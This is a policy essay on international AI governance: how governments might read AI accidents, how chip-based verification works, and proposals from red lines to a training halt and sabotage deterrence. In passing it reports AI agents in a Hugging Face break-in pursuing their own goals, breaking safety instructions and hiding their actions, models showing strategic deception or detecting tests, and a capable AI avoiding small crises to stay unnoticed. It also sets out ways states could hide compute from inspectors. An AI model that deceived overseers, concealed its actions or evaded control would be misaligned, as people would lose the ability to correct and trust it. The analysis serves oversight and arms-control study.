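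### Misreading, blame and delay

An accident that everyone can see creates common knowledge that it happened, but governments may still disagree about what it means. The UN panel gave two explanations of the Hugging Face break-in. The more ordinary one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more worrying one was that current training can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

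Suppose an American official and a Chinese official both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that training produces dangerous goals. The American thinks such a break-in is three times as likely if it does, and so moves to 25%. The Chinese official blames careless security, which would be equally likely whether or not training produces dangerous goals, and stays at 10%. They now disagree, even though they started with the same belief and saw the same event.

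Governments may also blame each other for an incident. In late 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code in cyberattacks, and Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Bengio cited the case as a sign that AI's usefulness to hackers was growing faster than defences against hacking. An American official could instead have concluded that the United States needed to stay further ahead of China. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some American and Chinese officials accused each other's countries of starting the outbreak, and scientific cooperation suffered.

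The break-in at Hugging Face was easier to interpret because OpenAI, an American company, was plainly responsible. If a Chinese model disabled an American power grid, many Americans would suspect an attack. Beijing would struggle to prove otherwise, because outsiders would have no evidence to measure comparable to the radiation detected over Sweden after Chernobyl.

The most serious objection is that the crisis could come too late. Financial regulators were able to write new rules after the 2008 crisis because banks still existed and people still ran them. An AI system capable of taking control would have a reason to avoid causing a smaller crisis first, since that would alert people to the danger. Less capable systems might still fail visibly, as they did in 2026, but governments could get used to such failures if each one ended without much harm.

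Suppose superintelligence is on course to cause a catastrophe, with a 70% chance that a serious but survivable accident happens first and a 50% chance that governments would then respond well enough to prevent the catastrophe. Waiting for an accident would prevent the catastrophe 35% of the time. If better preparation raised the chance of an adequate response to 80%, that would rise to 56%. Even perfect preparation to respond could not raise it above 70%, because in the remaining cases no accident would come first to warn governments.

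These figures are invented, but they suggest that governments should prepare for a crisis without relying on one. They could prepare partly by agreeing in advance how they would interpret an accident. If American and Chinese officials wrote down now which kinds of failure would convince them that training produces dangerous goals, they would find it harder to explain away the next accident.

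## How one government could check what another is building

Governments that agreed on the danger would still want to know whether the others were holding back. In the simple race described earlier, a government had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before it was worth doing the same. Promises alone would rarely make it that sure, so most proposed agreements depend on verification, in which one party checks that another is complying. Most of these proposals start with counting computer chips.

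### Why the proposals focus on chips

AI developers need algorithms, data and computing power. A thief can copy an algorithm onto a memory stick and leave the original in place. The chips that provide computing power are easier to track. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that large collections of chips use a lot of electricity, that sellers can refuse to supply them, and that their work comes in units an outsider could count.

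Very few companies make the best AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

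Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so the developer needs about 32,000 of them to finish in that time. Each uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the server, so together they draw about 32 megawatts (MW), as much as about 25,000 American homes. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that one draft treaty would allow, needs a hundredth as many chips. The prices below assume that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, an estimate from Scher and colleagues.

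| | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for 90 days | 32,000 | 320 |
| Power | 32 MW | 0.3 MW |
| Price of the chips | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Cooling equipment outside | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Units like those on ordinary commercial buildings |

A developer willing to wait could use fewer chips. With 3,200, the larger run would take about two and a half years and draw only 3 MW, though rivals would probably have better models by the time it finished.

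*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table draws on both and lists methods roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it shows | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and energy data | Where large data centres are, and roughly how powerful | Few | In use |
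| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Military purchases, business plans | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Inspections | Whether buildings and chips match what the owner declared | Chip designs, code, possibly models | Possible now |
| Records of computation | What declared chips did | Code, data and model weights | Needs research |
| Devices on or beside chips | How much each chip computes, and perhaps what | Potentially everything the chip processes | Mostly unbuilt |
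| Protection for whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false records, banned research | Whatever the person knows | Possible now |

### What satellites already show

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Analysts can count the cooling units in a satellite image, work out how much heat they remove, and estimate the power and number of chips inside.

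The research group Epoch AI has done this for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records that images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. SpaceX's S-1 filing later described a first cluster of about 210 MW. By June 2026 the cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, while the filing implied at least 830 MW. The match is impressive, but this wasn't a blind test, because the analysts also used SpaceX's figures. Their overall estimate is 946 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s.

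Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is closer to what an American intelligence agency would want to know about. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) ruled out one part of the campus because its buildings had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. Elsewhere they found four buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW. They concluded that three of the four were in use, partly from water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghosts around the fans, which appear when the blades are moving.

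The images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred that from Huawei's sales. They estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of Colossus 2's. The range is wide, but even at the bottom of it, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 80 days at the speed assumed above. At the central estimate, the run would take about 36 days, compared with less than three on Colossus 2.

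Washington can therefore be fairly confident that Horinger could train such a model, but not that it is doing so. The same chips might be used to answer customers' questions. Electricity records help a little, because AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power data would raise a false alarm about AI training.

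Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container, so the 320 chips in the smaller run would not stand out.

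The larger run would be detectable unless somebody hid it. A government could do that by putting 32,000 chips beside an aluminium smelter, which has a good reason to use that much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government makes a real effort to conceal them.

### Registers of chips

A register of chips could reveal a hidden site by showing that some chips were missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where they are, and update the entry with every sale. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a proposal that makers and sellers should also report each transfer, which would let the regulator check the owners' reports against theirs.

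Nobody has kept such a register, so it would start with gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. That would still be enough for about 30 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. A register would work better for new chips, because officials could follow each one from the factory.

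Software could confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a chip whose reply arrives within four milliseconds can be no more than 600 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless a device nearer the server answers in its place. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

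A complete register of chips would also be a list of targets, so a government that feared an attack on its AI projects would be reluctant to tell its rival where every chip was. It might want to leave out the chips its armed forces use.

### Inspections and records

Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site and look for undeclared ones without any new technology. They could also make surprise visits to suspicious sites, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, although no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may be reluctant to accuse each other so openly, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

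A total shutdown is the easiest to check, because inspectors only have to confirm that the power is off. If a data centre is allowed to keep serving customers, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work, ideally without seeing the models. Ansari reports that programs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner trying to disguise the work.

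Records of computation could provide better evidence. Ansari describes a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which chips regularly save copies of a model's weights during training. Inspectors receive only a hash of each copy, a short code that would no longer match if the developer later changed the copy. The inspectors then pick stretches of training at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats them to check whether the results match the saved copies. If they don't, the record is false.

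The number of checks inspectors need depends on how much computing the developer is hiding. Suppose the records cover all the chip time at a site the size of Colossus 2 for 90 days, and checking a false entry reliably exposes it. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would take up 2.9% of the chip time, so about 100 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding it. A secret run of 10²⁴ operations would take up 0.029%, and inspectors would need over 10,000 checks for the same chance. Real checks would be less reliable, partly because chips don't always give exactly the same result twice.

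These methods cover only hardware that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes another way to record a cluster's activity, explicitly excludes undeclared computers.

IFP, a Washington think tank, discusses a more novel option, in which an AI system inspects the secret material, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then wipes its memory. This might protect secrets well, but both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, and they would have made the agreement partly because they didn't trust AI.

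### Devices on or beside chips

Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that engineers could add to existing data centres. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things such as power use. Either could reveal work missing from the owner's records. But a tap able to recognise forbidden training could also be used to steal the model, so each government would want to take the other's devices apart before installing them.

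*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, proposes keeping the devices simple and sending their data to a separate data centre that both sides have verified. According to the study, this is workable for large data centres, but rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices would face severe political obstacles. A country might let a rival monitor its data centres but would probably refuse to let it monitor its drones.

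Chips could also monitor themselves. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and a determined owner might be able to tamper with them. Ansari describes a sturdier design that spreads up to 10,000 tiny security circuits across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Each circuit would stop part of the chip from working unless an authority kept renewing its licence.

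This would make a limit much easier to enforce, but whoever controlled the licences could switch off another country's AI, which would affect hospitals and banks as well as laboratories. Requiring several governments to approve each decision would help, although it might let one of them block action against itself.

Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. If companies started in December 2026, that would be between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Baker and colleagues think owners could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until engineers make substantial progress. IFP wrote in August 2026 that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on technical verification. It concluded that governments wanting a reliable agreement right away would probably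 have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

### People who report violations

A secret project also depends on people keeping quiet. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

If 500 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If only 20 know, it falls to 18%. AI is therefore making whistleblowing a less reliable check, since a company whose models do most of its programming can run a secret project with fewer people.

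Whistleblowers also need someone safe to tell. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and publish his warning within hours. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret data centre might go to prison for espionage, and so might an American who told one about a secret data centre at a military laboratory. An agreement could oblige governments to protect such people, but a government that is already cheating has a strong reason to break that promise too. Inspectors could interview staff in private and compare their accounts, and intelligence agencies would recruit informants whatever the agreement said.

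Using several methods together raises the chance of catching a violation. If three methods each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden site and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. But they may not fail independently, because a government that builds a secret site will probably disguise the building, buy unregistered chips and choose loyal staff.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

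Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Its inspectors compare a country's accounts of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and use cameras, seals, satellite images and environmental samples. A seal on a container of uranium doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as inspectors can tell that someone has broken it. Ansari argues that AI verification should aim for the same standard.

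Nuclear inspectors can measure things that have no equivalent in AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads to tell them apart without looking inside. Enriching uranium also leaves particles that a swab can pick up long afterwards, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model can be wiped and look the same as any other.

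The quantities that matter are also more stable for nuclear weapons than for AI. The IAEA has for decades treated about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. The computing power needed for a dangerous AI system is unknown, and will fall as researchers find better methods.

Iraq's weapons programme shows how hidden sites can defeat inspections. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while the government secretly worked towards a bomb, partly at the same complex. The agency then gained more power to look for undeclared activities. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that finding hidden computers is the part of AI verification most likely to fail.

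The IAEA is also a poor political precedent for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. It mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while these two admit inspectors only to civilian sites they have offered. If it finds a violation, it can report it to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. The missile treaty is a closer model because under it two rivals inspected each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by Chinese and Western scholars, draws on past cooperation of this kind, so researchers in both countries are at least considering how mutual checks might work.

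### Ways around a limit on chips

More efficient training would gradually undermine any fixed limit. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in just over four years. That is before self-monitoring chips could be widespread, even on Ansari's fastest timetable. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have far more data centres to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

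Developers could also spread their chips out, for example by putting the 32,000 chips in the example into 100 ordinary-looking buildings with 320 in each. Slow connections between sites make training less efficient, but start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links. A good register would still help, since a developer trying to avoid it would have to buy $1 billion worth of chips without anyone recording it. It would help less if the developer further trained an existing model, which can take much less computing power.

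Research is the hardest thing to check. A better training method may begin as an idea that someone tests on a few dozen chips, and once it works, anyone who learns it can use it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on such work, including whistleblowers, reviews of training code and search warrants. Scher acknowledges that some are not ready to use and that others may prove undesirable. Many people who would accept a limit on data centres would object to inspectors reading researchers' notes, and Chinese inspectors would have difficulty getting search warrants in the United States.

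## Agreements that have been proposed

Proposed agreements range from sharing test results to halting AI development for decades. The more a government would have to give up, the more convinced it must be that the danger is real and that its rivals will comply. A few proposals might work even if the United States and China never share a view of superintelligence.

### Shared tests, incident reports and red lines

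Governments could test frontier models in the same way, or report accidents in the same format, even if they disagreed completely about superintelligence. Each would test its own companies' models and tell the others its methods. No outsider would check the results, nobody would punish a government that stopped, and countries outside the arrangement could freely copy the tests. American and Chinese testers already test for some of the same risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 models for seven kinds of severe risk and found warning signs that several would engage in strategic deception.

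An agreement to test models would mostly produce information. A developer could still release a model that failed the tests, unless the governments had also agreed on red lines, meaning results they considered unacceptable.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to governments but suggested several, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without human approval, and on AI that people can't shut down. As of early December, the United States and China have announced no such agreement.

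Governments could accept some red lines without being convinced of the risk. A government that thinks AI will never escape human control gives up little by promising not to build AI that does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a red line that would be even easier to accept. According to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he told CBS News that the United States and China could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making weapons for bioterrorism. Shultz considers this a grudging concession, but it is a sensible place to start, since an engineered epidemic could kill people in both countries.

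Lines that deal with loss of control are harder to draft. When demand for a model rises, a cloud company's software automatically copies it onto more servers without a person approving each copy. A ban on unapproved copying would have to allow this ordinary business practice and still be strict enough to prevent an escape. Developers may also discover that a model has crossed a line only after training it, or may never discover it if the model detects that it is being tested.

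Supporters of red lines can point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so the same substance can be legal in a factory and illegal in an artillery shell. Governments have accepted that ambiguity since the convention took effect in 1997. But inspectors can usually work out what a factory is for, while nobody can yet reliably determine an AI system's goals.

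### Amodei's paced slowdown

Amodei's larger proposal is to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

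He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because studying alignment on the weak models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
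2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

Amodei wants China to join a slowdown, but he would not rely on it doing so. Until China joins, he thinks democracies should slow down only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. He argues, as quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that if Chinese projects pulled ahead, they would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if nothing went wrong, they could "militarily dominate democracies". To protect the lead, he would stop sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, tighten security at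 AI companies, and crack down on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei hopes for a year or two, which would require the chip controls to lengthen the US lead or China to slow down as well.

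Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is mostly about American law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block a dangerous model even while a company is using it only internally. In the essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, he said he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

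His most novel proposal is a waiting period. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. This would slow the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion while letting customers use the new model.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than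 a few months apart.

The delay hurts Anthropic more than it slows AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project in which the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the leading company kept up a 14-day wait throughout an intelligence explosion, AI that matches the best human researchers would arrive about two weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay such AI by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that even the legally required wait would provide much less than the year Amodei wants.

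Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so a safe slowdown probably requires an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sympathetic to Amodei's view that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Both could be right, since a country's lead can be long enough for a few months of precautions even if it needs years of slower progress.

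Another objection concerns who benefits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's second essay partly answers this by proposing to give regulatory power to an agency and licensed testers. A law would still have to stop the leading company from writing rules that only it could afford to follow.

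China would have a similar objection. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Threats might persuade China to sign, but a government that signed under pressure would have more reason to cheat, so the deal would need better inspectors. Bauschard adds that a huge American lead could make China think it was running out of time to respond, which might tempt it to act against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort.

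The United States has its own doubts about China. On 8 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the Center for American Progress reports. Some Chinese observers argue that if Americans were really worried, they would regulate their own companies before lecturing anyone else, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. A binding American limit on the pace of AI development would answer that complaint better than another speech, and would show China that Washington was willing to give something up.

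### The draft agreement to halt

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. Their November 2025 draft agreement is the most detailed of the proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, with a technical body to coordinate restrictions and inspections. Other powerful countries could join the council later, but the drafters want to keep it small enough to change the rules quickly.

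The limits on training have three tiers. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. That is a low limit, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. People could still use existing models, and the drafters would allow AI for specific purposes such as self-driving cars.

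To enforce the ceiling, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s running continuously would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and nearly five years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A small business could therefore keep a useful computer of its own. But someone who secretly linked 100 such computers could reach the upper limit in 18 days, so the drafters also want to know where the chips are.

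At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Each side would also use its own intelligence agencies, because neither would rely entirely on a shared inspectorate.

Limits on chips would not be enough if training became more efficient. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind today's language models cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would let a developer at the ceiling match what now takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1. So the draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. Developers doing approved runs would have to use methods from a permitted list. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could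 keep track of them through interviews, informants and intelligence work.

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt by the United States and China alone would not last, because developers elsewhere would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined. It would withhold AI chips and chipmaking machines from those that stayed out, and could impose sanctions and visa bans on them. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could disrupt the project by "other means at their disposal", which might include sabotage or an attack.

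The agreement would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The drafters suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Governments can control misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A cautious, globally monitored project exists to carry the work forward.

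Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before research resumes. These conditions are sensible, but countries could disagree about whether they had been met. A country that expected to fall behind once research resumed could always say that the experts didn't yet agree.

A country might also leave the agreement early. It would presumably face the same restrictions as countries that never joined, though the coalition would struggle to impose them on the United States or China. The drafters accept that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

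### Arguments over a halt

The most obvious drawback of a halt is losing the good that better AI could have done. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Suppose he is partly right, and more advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of the world's total. A ten-year halt would then lead to 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If superintelligence would otherwise have a chance of killing all 8 billion people, the halt would save more lives than it lost only if it cut that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points. For a 50-year halt, the figure would be 3.75 points.

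A 10% risk of extinction, which Scher and colleagues take seriously, is well above both thresholds if the halt would work. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might accept a ten-year halt but could not accept a fifty-year one. The calculation ignores AI's other benefits and all future generations. It also overstates the harm of a halt if existing models and specialised medical AI can find some of the cures, as the drafters hope.

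Critics who accept that trade-off might prefer a short pause in which AI is used to solve alignment. The drafters think this could work with much more caution than companies now show, but they call it an irresponsible gamble because an AI strong enough to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to trust. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

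Surveillance is a harder objection, because the agreement itself creates the danger. Governments would track researchers, watch data centres and decide which ideas people may study. A ruler could use the same powers against political opponents. Scher and colleagues concede this but argue that the present course is worse, because if one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts publication of nuclear research. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries.

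Their comparison is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. For someone who doubts it will ever arrive, the surveillance is the only certain part of the comparison. The safeguards also matter less in a country whose courts do not restrain its government, such as China, which would be one of the two countries in charge.

Other countries could fairly complain that the plan would let the two AI leaders decide how much AI everyone else may have. The drafters reply that the Executive Council should reflect the actual distribution of power, and that two members can act faster than 200. But the two chief enforcers would also be the governments most capable of breaking the rules. If China caught the United States cheating, the council would probably not sanction one of its own two members.

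Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, so they set the ceiling low and would let governments change it. They also want to stop before anyone trains AI that can do much of the work of AI research. After that, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control how people used existing models. In late 2025, stopping in time seemed possible. As of December 2026, AI is doing a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so an agreement signed now might need the more invasive controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

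Because existing chips would stay in place, a government could expel the inspectors from a data centre the size of Colossus 2 and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under three days, before most other governments had decided how to respond. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time needed to a decade or more. The drafters chose to keep the chips because people want to go on using AI. They rely instead on strong inspections and a willingness to punish offenders.

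That willingness could start a war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without starting one, but Iraq then put more effort into a secret nuclear programme. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be far more dangerous, because both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues would try diplomacy and sanctions first, and argue that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. Even so, a leader would have good reason not to attack if they thought the secret project had a 5% chance of succeeding and an attack had a 20% chance of leading to nuclear war. If other governments knew that, the threat of force would deter only weaker countries.

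### A joint international project

Under some proposals, governments would build powerful AI together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that member states run one secure, safety-focused project, share its benefits, and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. This resembles the American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear plants under one international authority. Like that plan, it would make violations easier to recognise, because any large AI project outside the consortium would be illegal.

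A joint project would remove much of the reason to race. It would also give up fewer benefits than a halt, so it might suit governments that fear a careless race but think careful engineers could build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone currently could, but they would accept a global project once alignment researchers had a good record. A joint project could lose control of a machine as easily as a national one, and it would have fewer outside rivals to notice its mistakes.

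The project would need more trust than any other proposal. American and Chinese engineers would work on the same system, and each government would worry that the other was taking the methods home to a secret laboratory. Whoever controlled the system's final instructions could also dominate everyone else. Requiring several governments to approve important decisions would reduce that danger, but would not protect countries without a vote, or citizens if the governments acted together against them.

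### A coalition of smaller powers

Countries that don't build frontier models could try to stop those that do from developing superintelligence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that would ban dangerous AI development among its members, verify compliance, and put economic pressure on countries that refused to join. Each new member would add to this pressure, until even the great powers preferred to join.

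A few smaller countries already have unusual leverage because AI chips depend on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. The members of such an agreement would all need to believe strongly that superintelligence is dangerous, but the United States and China would not have to believe it at first.

But the United States has leverage over these countries too. Taiwan relies on American weapons, South Korea relies on American troops, and Dutch chipmaking machines use light sources built in San Diego. Cutting off new chips would also leave existing data centres running and encourage China to finish building its own supply chain. A large coalition would be harder to pressure than the Netherlands alone, but the governments of India, Malaysia and Singapore have mostly asked for access to AI and help using it safely, and have shown little sign of wanting to confront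 the great powers over superintelligence.

A smaller coalition could still be useful without cutting off anyone's chip supply. Its members could draft a treaty in advance, agree on tests and offer inspectors who work for neither the US nor the Chinese government.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that if a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that knowing this would discourage states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the great powers are already in this position.

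A rival could start with spying, then secretly spoil a training run using hackers or insiders. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling system with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Governments could make this threat for different reasons, as long as each believed that a rival's superintelligence would be terrible for it. One might fear losing control of AI, while another might fear American domination.

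In nuclear deterrence, each side can see a missile launch and knows what it means, but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. Suppose a government thinks that sabotage has a 20% chance of starting a war, and that the war would be half as bad as a rival's superintelligence. If the sabotage were certain to work, it would be worthwhile whenever the project had more than a 10% chance of producing superintelligence. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit a project that would have failed anyway.

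Hidden projects cause the opposite problem, because a government can't sabotage a laboratory it hasn't found. If AI research sped up suddenly, intelligence agencies might also notice too late. And sabotage may achieve little, since a company can restore a spoiled model from a backup or move its staff to another site. In about 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

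Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments tell each other which actions would provoke which attacks, build data centres away from cities to spare civilians, and accept some inspections so that nobody strikes by mistake. These are good ideas, but each one makes MAIM more like an agreement. The rivals would have to discuss limits, admit inspectors and trust their findings. Without those steps, two nuclear powers would each have to guess correctly, perhaps every few months, whether the other had gone too far.

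Deterrence also does nothing to make AI safe in the long run. It might keep rivals from building AI advanced enough to provoke an attack, while AI below that level continued to improve. A government that expected to lose the contest might decide to sabotage its rivals now rather than later.

### The proposals compared

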